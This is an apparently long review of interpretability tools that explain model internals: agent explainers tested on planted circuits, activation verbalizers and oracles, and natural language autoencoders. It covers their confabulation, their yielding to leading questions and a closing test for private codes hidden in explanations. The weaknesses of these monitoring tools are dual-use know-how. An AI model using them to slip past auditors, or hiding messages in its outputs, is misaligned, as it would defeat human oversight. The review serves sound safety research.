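The scores for general roles overstate the explainers' accuracy, because 72 of the 163 components have the same role and an explainer that always chose it would score 0.44. The descriptions are a harder test, and the best agent earned only 59 percent of the available points.

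As in *FIND*, the explainers were better at the overall pattern than at the details. Gemini scored 0.83 on the circuit's task but 0.59 on its components. Much of this gap may arise because an explainer can guess the task from the example inputs and outputs without looking inside the network. Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the circuits without HyVE's fixed steps. It matched HyVE's accuracy on the task, but in four cases it never loaded the network, and in another 12 it observed activations without intervening on them. A correct description of a circuit's task is therefore weak evidence that the explainer has understood how the circuit performs it.

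The stronger models rarely proposed roles that conflicted with their observations. In a sample of 17 components, human raters gave these models' proposals an average of 1.94 out of 2 for how well the agent's observations supported them. The tests were weaker. In a network that detects spam keywords, one agent proposed that an MLP layer recognized spam by combining information from earlier tokens, but the layer judged each token separately. The agent's planned intervention didn't test the claim about earlier tokens. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, with an average rating of 1.71 out of 2, but almost half of its attempts to run code failed. Newer models would probably make fewer coding errors, which might improve GPT-5.4's results more than Claude's.

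Testing improved the explanations somewhat. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing step, Gemini's description score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 and Claude's from 0.58 to 0.51, while GPT-5.4's barely changed. Most of what these agents get right comes from their first proposal, before any intervention.

### Does success carry over to natural units?

One objection to all these tests is that planted units are simpler than natural ones. A *FIND* function follows a rule that its designer could write down, and a compiled circuit has only about two components on average. A natural neuron may respond to several things at different strengths, and several parts of a network may do the same job. Schwettmann and colleagues accept this objection for *FIND*, describing it as a test of abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for explaining real models.

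There is little reason to trust an explainer on a complicated unit if it can't describe a simple one with a known function. But some failures on planted functions may not carry over to natural neurons. *FIND*'s agents had to guess which words would activate a function, while an explainer for a natural neuron normally starts with texts that activate it. The planted exceptions, such as a rule that fails only for countries in Asia, are also rather arbitrary and may be rare in natural units. Some natural units do have conditions that are just as easy to miss, though, like the GPT-2 neuron that was active on the names of weekdays only when they followed "on".

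The strength of the objection depends partly on how messy natural units are. If Cammarata's preliminary estimate is right that most neuron poles have one main function, planted neurons with a single concept are a more realistic test than they seemed in 2023. But the estimate concerns neurons, and it offers little evidence about circuits in which many components interact.

There is some direct evidence that the ranking of explainers on artificial neurons carries over to natural ones, at least in image models. MAIA's developers ran their test with generated images on both kinds of neuron. MAIA beat MILAN on both and was often about as good as human experts. In a later study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), MAIA was less dependable on natural neurons, even with a newer model, GPT-4o. On the first run, it gave no description for about 10 of 100 neurons in one image model and 20 of 100 in another.

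In a more demanding comparison, Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on a natural circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The analysis of this circuit was published after the reported training cutoffs of the models behind the agents, so those models are unlikely to have memorized it. The researchers used interventions to work out each component's role, and three people graded the agents' descriptions by majority vote.

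| Model running the agent | Score on planted components | Natural components: correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini described planted components best and natural ones by far the worst. If partly correct answers earned half a point, it would score 0.2 on the natural circuit, compared with 0.9 for Claude and 0.75 for GPT-5.4. Scores aren't comparable between the two tests because the graders and the number of components differ, and ten components from one circuit are too few to establish which model explains better. Still, someone choosing an explainer by benchmark score would have picked Gemini, which was wrong about seven of the ten natural components.

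Gemini erred mostly by treating a component as a cause of the answer because its activity was correlated with the answer. Some components in the natural circuit looked important when researchers converted their outputs into next-token scores, but intervening on them had little effect. The circuit also had backup components that could perform the same function as others. The planted networks probably contain few such components, since their training penalizes contributions from outside the intended circuit.

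## Does a model that answers questions about an activation read it or guess?

An experimenter gives a verbalizer an activation by writing a prompt with a placeholder, such as "The country of origin for x", and putting the target model's vector in the position of "x". The verbalizer then continues the text. If it continues with "Pakistan", it may have read the country from the activation or supplied it from its own knowledge.

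### From patching to activation oracles

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, need no training when the verbalizer is a copy of the target, because a copy can make some sense of the target's vectors. Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes by inserting the last token's vector at each layer of the verbalizer in turn. A model with 32 layers gives 32 answers, and the attempt counts as a success if any of them contains the right word. This rule is generous, since an attempt would succeed about 28 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³²) if each answer had an independent 1 percent chance of being right by luck.

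LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced at the end of 2024, trains the verbalizer. The target model holds conversations under a standing instruction, for example to talk like a pirate. The verbalizer receives activations from these conversations and learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

In December 2025, *Activation Oracles* extended this method to more kinds of question. An oracle's prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, then one placeholder per activation, then the question. After the oracle's second layer, the software changes the vector *h* at each placeholder:

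*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here *v* is the target's activation and ‖ ‖ means a vector's length. The formula keeps the direction of *v* but gives it the length of *h*. If *v* has length 50 and *h* has length 10, the software shrinks *v* to a fifth of its length before adding it to *h*. LatentQA overwrote *h* instead of adding to it. When the oracle's developers tried overwriting at the second layer, the vectors at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training.

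### What the oracles practice on

The oracles for open models train on about a million examples from three tasks.

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | The words just before or just after the tokens that the activations came from |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes or no, for questions such as "Is this statement true?" |
| Standing instructions | 64,000 | Answers about the instructions the target was following |

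Predicting nearby text needs no labels, because any document contains the answers. In half of these examples, the oracle gets a single activation and must write the passage that came before or after its token.

Adding training tasks generally helped. The developers compared training mixtures on 12 combinations of model and test, and the full mixture did best on 10. The oracles also answered yes-or-no questions from seven datasets they had not trained on, where untrained copies of the same models scored close to chance.

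Half of the prediction task is rebuilding text that the target has already read, which gives the oracle practice in text inversion. The developers knew of this risk, so they supplied only one activation in two thirds of the classification examples. An oracle given activations for the whole text could often rebuild the text and classify that instead.

The risk is hard to avoid in supervised training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that such training requires examples where researchers already know what an activation encodes. In practice, researchers mostly know what the text says, so an auditor who wants to learn anything else has to hope that the training generalizes.

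### The same score without the activation

Li and colleagues began their critique with a test that earlier work had used for both Patchscopes and LatentQA. The target reads a fragment such as "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. Five similar tasks concern dishes, products, stars, and the sports and positions of athletes. Li and colleagues then left out the activations and gave an ordinary copy of the model the fragment and the question as text. These are the average shares of correct answers:

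| Model | Patchscopes | LatentQA | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

A verbalizer can therefore get a typical score on this test without learning anything about the target. LatentQA beat the text-only model on a few tasks, such as naming an athlete's sport with Llama (0.84 versus 0.76). But an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, which penalized the wordier text-only model.

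The paper first appeared in 2025 as *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* and was published under its present title at ICML in 2026. The 2026 version includes a rerun of Patchscopes, in which the Llama average rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the order in which the computations ran. The higher average is still well below the text-only score, and a method whose results change this much between runs is hard to rely on.

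The text-only result shows that a verbalizer wouldn't need the activation if it had the text. Li and colleagues tested whether the text could be recovered from the activation by training separate models to rebuild the target's input from activations at layer 15. Given the activations of every token, these models rebuilt the text almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between two texts. An ordinary Llama model that read only the rebuilt text averaged 0.64 on the six tasks, the same as LatentQA.

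A single activation preserves much less of the input text. The best inversion model scored 13 on BLEU and tended to get the structure right and the details wrong. For example, it turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Answering from this flawed text still scored 0.31 on average, compared with 0.10 for Patchscopes when it also had one activation and one attempt. Inversion therefore fully explains LatentQA's score on this test and partly explains the scores of verbalizers that see a single vector.

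### Facts that only the target has learned

A better test needs facts that the text doesn't contain and the verbalizer doesn't know. Li and colleagues wrote profiles of 72 fictional people, each with a home country and a favorite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They trained the target on 500 biographies and interviews per person, but didn't show these to the verbalizer. The target then read only "My name is" followed by a name, and the verbalizer had to supply the facts.

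The profiles came in three versions. In the plausible version, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, the researchers reassigned the facts at random, so he comes from France and likes skiing. The fantasy version has made-up names and facts, such as Gravos Brixuna of Veloria, who likes Zephyrball. The table gives the average share of correct answers over the six facts, for Llama.

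| What the target learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible facts | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled facts | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy facts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LatentQA appeared to work as long as a name was a good clue to the answer. Patchscopes kept some of its score on the shuffled facts, but mostly on sports and board games, where there are few likely answers. A text-only model that also got 32 attempts per question averaged 0.08 without any activations.

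Li and colleagues then scored the answers about the shuffled target against the original, plausible profiles. LatentQA named the original country 94 percent of the time and the country the target had learned 3 percent of the time. For example, an auditor would have read that Mohammad Aziz was from Pakistan, even though the target had been trained to say France.

Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer was drawing on its own knowledge, but it may have read "Pakistan" from the activation. The target started as the same Llama model, so it presumably also associated the name with Pakistan, and its activation may have encoded that association alongside the new fact or instead of it. In that case, "Pakistan" would describe the activation correctly but mislead readers about what the target would say.

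In a further experiment, Li and colleagues gave the knowledge to the verbalizer instead, by training it on a larger set of fantasy profiles. LatentQA averaged 0.24 with a target that had also learned these facts and 0.27 with an ordinary Llama target that had never seen them. If the verbalizer reported only what the target knew, the second score should have been zero. Part of both scores may be luck, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the target's knowledge made no visible difference.

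The zeros for the fantasy facts are weaker evidence than they look. The target had learned the facts, since it correctly completed sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from" 50 to 92 percent of the time, depending on the kind of fact. But the activations came from a different sentence, "My name is Gravos Brixuna", which doesn't require the target to recall his favorite sport. The activation may not have contained that fact, in which case no verbalizer could have found it. To answer correctly, a verbalizer would also have had to spell out "Zephyrball", a word that wasn't in its training data.

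### One question under three conditions

Anyone using a verbalizer can check for these errors by asking the same question three times. Suppose the target has learned that Mohammad Aziz is from France and that Maria Silva is from Japan. The user asks "What country is this person from?" and leaves out the name, because the verbalizer could guess a country from it.

- **Real activation.** The verbalizer receives the target's activation from "My name is Mohammad Aziz".
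- **Text only.** The verbalizer receives that sentence as text and no activation.
- **Unrelated activation.** The verbalizer receives the target's activation from "My name is Maria Silva".

| Real activation | Text only | Unrelated activation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Pakistan | Japan | The verbalizer reads what the target has learned |
| Pakistan | Pakistan | Brazil | It gets the name, or an association with the name, and misses what the target has learned |
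| Pakistan | Pakistan | Pakistan | The activation makes no difference, and the answer comes from the question or from habit |
| France | France | Japan | The verbalizer already knows the fact or can infer it from the text, so the question can't show whether it reads the target's knowledge |

A single correct answer may be luck, so the experimenter has to test many names and compare the rates of correct answers. Suppose the verbalizer names the country that the target learned for 40 of 100 people when given the real activation, for 5 when given only the text, and for 4 when given someone else's activation. Then about 35 of the 40 correct answers depend on something in the activation that the verbalizer couldn't get from the text. The text-only model should have the same practice in giving short answers, or it may score lower because of its answer style.

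Li and colleagues ran the first two conditions. Their verbalizer matched 94 percent of the original countries, which it could do only if the names reached it somehow, so the result fits the second row. They also suggest a version that needs no planted facts. It uses inputs to which the target and the verbalizer give different answers, and tests whether the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the target's activation.

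### How the oracles' developers responded

*Activation Oracles* ran this test on a new set of shuffled profiles because the original data weren't public. It left out the fantasy version so that every answer would be a word the oracle had already learned. For three open models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent with an untrained verbalizer to about 14 percent with a fully trained oracle. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent, though extra training tasks made no clear difference to its accuracy.

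Shuffling removes the clues in the names, so these scores are some evidence that the oracles read facts the target had learned. It is unclear how much they read, because an untrained verbalizer is a weak baseline. It is worse at giving a short answer of the right kind, and a trained oracle might gain a few points just by always naming a popular sport. Giving the trained oracle another person's activation would show how many points come from such guesses.

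The developers argue that 14 percent may be closer to the maximum than it sounds. In a related test by Li and colleagues, linear probes trained on the activations identified only about 25 percent of the facts. The targets' own knowledge was also fragile. They correctly answered over 80 percent of open questions such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?", but only about 55 percent of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing would get 50 percent right. The oracles for Qwen and Llama did better on the yes-or-no questions than the targets themselves. If that result holds up, the oracles read facts in the activations that the targets failed to use.

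The developers' main evidence comes from models trained to keep a secret, where the answer isn't in the prompt. In its summary of the work, Anthropic nevertheless accepts much of the criticism. For example, a model's activations may represent several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish, which the oracle may infer itself. Anthropic calls such an oracle "too expressive" and adds that, in the worst case, it may confabulate plausible guesses.

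*Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026) traces some of the guessing to LatentQA's training questions. Many of them ask about details of a long prompt that an activation may not preserve, so the oracle learns to answer even when it lacks the information. The researchers replaced these questions with ones about the target's own reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a chain of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

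This change raised the average score on the paper's new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Adding activations from several layers, a stronger injection and text written by the target model raised it to 0.435. But Sonnet judged whether the text was enough to answer a question, and only a text-only run can confirm that judgment. The paper reports one such comparison, in which the question was why a model was about to go back on its reasoning. An older oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50, which was better than the target model scored with the full text.

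### Leading questions and confident inventions

The wording of a question affects the answer. Li and colleagues put four paraphrases of each question to LatentQA, and accuracy fell by an average of 4.4 percentage points. One paraphrase cut accuracy on questions about the origins of dishes by as much as 60 percent. For the New Zealand coin, LatentQA answered "the New Zealand dollar" when asked for the country's "monetary unit", but named the fifty-cent coin itself when asked for the "legal tender".

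Suggestions in the question can do more damage. When the question included a tentative guess that the currency was the forint, LatentQA still gave the correct answer, the New Zealand dollar. When the question stated that the currency "must be" the shekel, LatentQA answered that it was "indeed the Shekel". An auditor who asks "Is the model trying to deceive the user?" runs the same risk. The developers of activation oracles wrote two versions of the question for each of their tests on secrets, used separate prompts to choose the better one, and reported its results. An auditor who doesn't know the answer can't choose a question this way.

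Some apparent failures come from a bias toward one answer. Jakkli and colleagues reported in March 2026 that oracles were close to chance at detecting sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Building Better Activation Oracles* found that oracles based on Qwen tended to answer "No" to everything. On one sycophancy task, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, but its AUC was 0.83, so it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was right. AUC also varied less than accuracy with the wording. To use these probabilities, an auditor needs some cases with known answers to set the threshold for counting an answer as "Yes".

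When asked open questions, the oracles tend to invent details. *Activation Oracles* acknowledges that they often guess wrong, and that they usually answer anyway because they were not trained to express uncertainty. The new training questions at first led to more invented details, because the oracle made more specific claims. The other changes then raised its score for avoiding invented details from 68.8 to 84.6 percent.

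Asking the same question repeatedly also helps. In a test with hidden words, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. Accuracy on the answered questions rose from 46.6 to 94.3 percent, but the oracle answered only 19.4 percent of them. Out of 100 questions, an auditor would get about 18 correct answers, one wrong one and 81 blanks. Requiring agreement filters out random inventions but not consistent ones. For example, a verbalizer that associates Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan would probably answer "Pakistan" all ten times.

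### Rebuilding the text on purpose

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, try to reduce false claims by relying entirely on text inversion. In their system, AVPO, one model tries to reconstruct the target model's input text from a single activation, without seeing any question. A second model then answers questions from that text alone. If an answer is wrong, a person can check whether the error was already in the reconstructed text.

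The first model starts by learning to copy source texts from activations. It then writes eight versions of each text and learns to prefer the better ones, according to this reward:

reward = 0.35 × gist + 0.35 × detail + 0.30 × names and numbers

The first two terms measure how well the second model can answer a general and a specific question from the rebuilt text. The third is an F1 score for the names and numbers that the rebuilt text shares with the original.

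On activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AVPO scored 0.61, compared with 0.42 for an activation oracle and 0.48 for LatentQA, all retrained on the same data. The comparison favors AVPO somewhat, because Qwen3-32B both supplied the rewards in training and graded the test. AVPO's texts also became repetitive. In 28 percent of them, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats.

Another model graded the experiment on invention, which used 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes. The last row gives the results when the second model got no text.

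| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Correct sex | Key finding recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| LatentQA | 0.09 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| AVPO before preference training | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| AVPO | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| No text | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

The oracle gave a false name for nearly every patient. AVPO rarely did, but it almost never gave the right name either, so it mostly gave no name where the oracle gave a false one. That is still an improvement for an auditor. It probably comes from the two-stage design, which lets the second model give no answer when the rebuilt text contains no name. Preference training doesn't explain it, since false names were slightly rarer before that training. Preference training also removed AVPO's information about the patient's sex, which it then identified no better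 than a model given no text.

AVPO's scores measure how much of the input text an activation preserves, and its training rewards only that. The critique doesn't undermine those scores, because AVPO doesn't claim to reveal what the target model has added to the text. An auditor who already has the prompt would therefore learn little from AVPO.

### Reading across model families

Most verbalizers read activations from copies of themselves. When Li and colleagues used LatentQA to have Ministral read Llama's activations, its accuracy on the six tasks was between 0 and 20 percent. For example, it answered that paella comes from Japan. They note that they may not have trained Ministral adequately.

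*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports much better results with a small adapter network, which translates one model's activations into input vectors for another model, the verbalizer. The adapter first learns to help the verbalizer rebuild the source text, and then the two train together on about 950,000 questions about such texts. The paper scores answers with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of the correct one. Qwen3-4B reading Llama's activations scored 0.369, about the same as Llama reading its own with this method (0.379) or with LatentQA (0.370).

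The paper includes a control that many others lack, in which the trained verbalizer received the question but not the activation. It still did fairly well on classification, which suggests that many of those answers follow from the question's wording or from common patterns. It did much worse on specific facts and summaries, so the complete system must get some of those answers from the activation.

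This rules out the third row of the table of controls, at least for facts and summaries, but not the second. All the questions are about the input text, so a verbalizer that rebuilt the text and answered from it would get the same score. Using another model family doesn't solve this, because Qwen and Llama have both learned that paella comes from Spain and that Aziz is a common name in Pakistan. The test would need questions about something only the target had learned, such as the shuffled profiles.

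## If text can rebuild an activation, is the text true?

Activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, but a natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need them. One model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in text, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text. The result is then compared with the original activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that the developers count an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. This standard is easy to apply to any number of activations, but an explanation can meet it without being true.

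### How an NLA learns to write

Both models start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives the activation through a placeholder in its prompt, as in the earlier methods. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a simple learned formula turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into a guess at the original activation.

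An untrained verbalizer wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained it and the reconstructor on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and asked Claude what a language model must be "thinking about" where each text stopped. Claude saw the text but not the activation, so its summaries were guesses. For a passage that broke off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude noted the formal style of a historical chronicle and the need to finish the dynasty's name. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries.

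After the warm start, reinforcement learning takes over and Claude's summaries are no longer needed. Training minimizes this loss:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation. The reward for a description is −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², where *h* is the original activation, first scaled to length 1, and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one. Descriptions that allow a better reconstruction therefore become more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from writing very differently from how it did after the warm start.

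The developers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

*h̄* is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives a mean squared error of 0.40 and the NLA's error is 0.08, the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.40 = 0.8. The warm start typically brought FVE to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models. FVE grew by roughly the same amount each time the number of training steps doubled.

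These formulas don't measure whether a description is true. As Šekrst and Geld argue, a good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, and a false description can do that too. For example, a model might have only two possible activations, one for texts about dogs and one for texts about bread. If a verbalizer wrote "bread" for every dog text and "dogs" for every bread text, a reconstructor that had learned the swap would rebuild every activation perfectly, and the FVE would be 1.

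Real NLAs have some protection against this. The reconstructor starts as a language model that already associates the word "dogs" with dogs, so at first a true description should usually produce a better reconstruction than a false one. The warm start and the penalty then keep the text close to ordinary English. Without a warm start, some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs ended in garbled text even though FVE rose.

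Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, had independently developed nearly the same method two months earlier, using the open model Qwen3-8B. His warm start used LatentQA's questions and the prediction of nearby tokens instead of Claude's summaries. To check that the descriptions were specific, he rebuilt an activation from each one and searched 1,000 originals for the closest match, which was the right activation 95.7 percent of the time. He cautioned that this mostly showed that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, and did not show that the descriptions were good.

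Many of the descriptions were false. For a text in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the description said that Sarah gives away marbles. On prompts such as "4 * 7 =", the verbalizer never produced an exact two-digit answer in 50 attempts, and mostly produced numbers such as 5, 10 or 12. A linear probe identified the first digit of the answer every time, so the activation contained that information but the verbalizer's output omitted it.

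### Anthropic's tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests in which they could tell what an activation should encode. In each test, a grader used the explanation to answer a question with a known answer. Scores on all five improved during training, although some gains were small. On the classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6's NLA rose only from 83 to 86 percent. The researchers acknowledge that a model with the full input text would probably do well on all five tests, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing NLAs.

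FVE is a poor basis for comparing NLAs of different models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs throughout training but did best on four of the five tests.

The researchers also checked whether the explanations described the input accurately. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims and check them against the text. About 64 percent of claims about themes were accurate, but only 28 percent of claims about named entities and 24 percent of claims about details were. These rates stayed roughly constant during training, while writing quality steadily declined.

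False claims were usually related to the text, like the Korean source that the passage never named, but some were not. For example, the explanation of the carrot couplet quotes a line about "wearing my white jacket" that appears nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic therefore advises reading the explanations for their themes and confirming findings by other methods.

Repetition is another sign that a claim is true. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, and claims that appeared at several of those tokens were more likely to be true than claims that appeared at only one. This check is easy to run and should filter out random inventions, but it can't filter out errors that the verbalizer makes consistently on a certain kind of text, because those would also repeat across tokens.

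They also tried using the reconstructor as a fact checker, deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The effect was too noisy to judge single claims. Because related false claims can help reconstruction, they can also earn some reward. For example, an explanation that wrongly names a chronicle of the Joseon dynasty still indicates that the text is about Korean history.

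### Starting from false summaries

If Claude's guesses set the style of the explanations, they may also set the content. In 2026, researchers in MATS, a training program for AI safety research, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. They used Anthropic's released code with a fifth of the usual number of documents and changed only what Claude wrote for the warm start.

In one version, every summary ended with a sentence adapted from the Roman senator Cato: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added this sentence to its explanations. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. In another version, Claude wrote a love of Carthage into the summaries, using metaphors about merchant networks. Carthage still appeared in 9 percent of explanations after 100 steps, 0.6 percent after 200 steps, and 0.2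 percent at the end of the run, when the remaining mentions showed no affection for the city.

The method passed these two tests, so an opinion that Claude puts into every summary will probably not survive training and be mistaken for the target's own. The sentence about Carthage was the same for every activation, so it couldn't help the reconstructor tell one activation from another, and it took up space in an explanation limited to 150 tokens. But a false claim that varies with the input can help the reconstructor.

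The MATS researchers tested that case by asking Claude for statements related to each text but entirely false. For an advertisement for a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fishing villages in 14th-century Portugal. It still quoted the text's last word, "wheat", correctly, as it almost always did. Once training was finished, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in explanations of 1,000 new texts, giving generous partial credit.

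| Warm start | FVE at the end | Claims true of the text, after warm start | Claims true of the text, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs have almost the same FVE, the measure that training optimizes, but one is right about ten times as often as the other. A developer who saw only the FVE could not tell which one was right more often. Denamganaï cites the result as a sign that the training objective does not select against false explanations.

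Training made the false explanations only slightly more accurate, from 0.08 to 0.7 percent. The fall from 21 to 7.6 percent in the ordinary run is more worrying for anyone who uses NLAs, because nobody had tried to make that NLA produce false explanations.

### What the reconstructor uses

Text that is more than 99 percent false can still rebuild an activation well. The MATS researchers suggest that a few true details, above all the last token, may account for most of the reconstruction. Claude's warm-start instructions require the final part of every summary to describe how the text ends, and the trained verbalizers still follow this format.

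*Some observations about NLA explanations* (2026) tested which parts of an explanation matter for reconstruction, using the released NLA for Gemma 3 12B. Nearly all of its explanations have three paragraphs: one on the kind of document, one that quotes and interprets the context, and one on the final token. Deleting the last paragraph damaged the reconstruction far more than deleting the first two together, which did only modest damage. The MATS researchers then trained an NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraph of each summary. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after about two thirds of the usual number of steps.

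One of them later tried a warm start without any descriptions, in which the verbalizer learned to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. After reinforcement learning, this NLA also reached an FVE of 0.67, but its quotes were inaccurate. Given an article about a television network's dispute with a web developer, it wrote a loose imitation that ended on the correct word. This was a quick experiment, but its result is consistent with the others. Very different kinds of text, some mostly false, all lead to an FVE just below 0.7.

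The last token can't fully account for how well an activation is rebuilt, because activations at word tokens are much easier to rebuild than those at spaces and punctuation marks. A token such as "rhythmic" reveals a lot about what the model is processing, but a line break could appear almost anywhere, so the rest of the explanation probably matters more at a line break, like the one after "grab it".

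Using the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time, and checked whether each change made the reconstruction noticeably worse. Only about 2 percent did. This is a lower bound, because the test misses many real effects. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the reconstruction revealed the topic only 28 percent of the time. If the test on claims were equally insensitive, the true share would still be only about 7.5 percent.

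The reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but became much worse when Dingeto hid the content words. So the words matter, but the reconstructor seems to use them together as evidence of the text's general subject, and a single wrong detail has little effect on the reconstruction. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as the gist, which suggests that the activations barely encoded many of the details.

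This could explain much of the confabulation. Claude had the whole text when it wrote the warm-start summaries, and it was encouraged to include examples from the text. The verbalizer learned to write in the same style, but it works from a single activation, which may not preserve any exact wording. It therefore produces quotations even when the activation has no wording to quote, much as an oracle answers questions about details that its activation lacks.

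### Which activation, and which claim?

A reconstruction score does not distinguish between an explanation's ability to identify its activation among many others and its ability to help someone tell a true claim about that activation from a false one. Denamganaï tested the two abilities separately on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using activations from 40 real chat conversations.

Testing human readers on this scale was impractical, so the reconstructor replaced them. It turned each candidate explanation into a vector, and the winning explanation was the one whose vector was closest in direction to the original activation. This setup favors the NLA because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer and the comparison uses the real activation, which a human reader would never have.

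The first test compared the NLA's explanation of an activation with explanations of activations from eight other conversations. The matching explanation won all 320 comparisons. The second test compared the NLA's explanation with copies in which another model had falsified one claim. For example, one explanation made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance, and the copy replaced "trademark" with "copyright". The original won only 60.2 percent of these comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Copies with two or four falsified claims were no easier to reject.

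The geometry explains the difference. The reconstructor normally misses the activation by an angle of about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves the rebuilt vector by about 1.6 degrees, but almost exactly sideways, at a right angle to the existing error. For small angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives a good approximation of the new error:

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

A falsified claim added 0.06 degrees of error on average, while an explanation of a different activation added 23.86. For vectors of length 1, the squared error is 2 − 2 cos(angle), so the normal error of 22 degrees gives a loss of about 0.146. The loss is still about 0.146 with one false claim, but rises to about 0.607 with the wrong explanation. Training therefore strongly pushes the verbalizer to explain different activations differently, but gives it almost no push to correct "copyright" to "trademark". A light paraphrase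 that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees, so it would raise the loss more than the false claim.

The 60.2 percent figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 47.1 to 72.8 percent, which includes chance. It comes from one released NLA and covers only 35 conversations, because a judge confirmed a change in meaning for only 48 percent of the copies with one altered claim. Still, there are signs of a weak preference for truth, since mechanically replacing one word without making a definite false claim gave win rates of 48 to 51 percent.

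A more serious problem is that the experiment assumes the NLA's own explanation is true. Denamganaï states this assumption openly, but the other studies of Qwen2.5-7B suggest that most of such an explanation is false. If the original claim was already false, the comparison is between two false claims, and there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to favor either. Suppose half of the comparisons were like this and the original won half of those. It would have won about 70 percent of the comparisons in which its claim was true, which is better than 60 percent but still far from reliable.

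All the altered claims concerned the conversation, so anyone with the transcript could have checked them. Denamganaï did not test claims about the model's plans or intentions, for which the result could be better or worse. He regards claims about the input as the easy case. They are easier for a person to check, but an activation might encode an intention more strongly than a detail from an earlier message.

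### Codes that survive a paraphrase

A verbalizer and a reconstructor that train together could also develop a private code, in which the words carry information that an ordinary reader doesn't see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by changing the form of the explanations but not their meaning: they paraphrased them, shuffled the bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Summarizing an explanation in two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but a summary also removes ordinary information.

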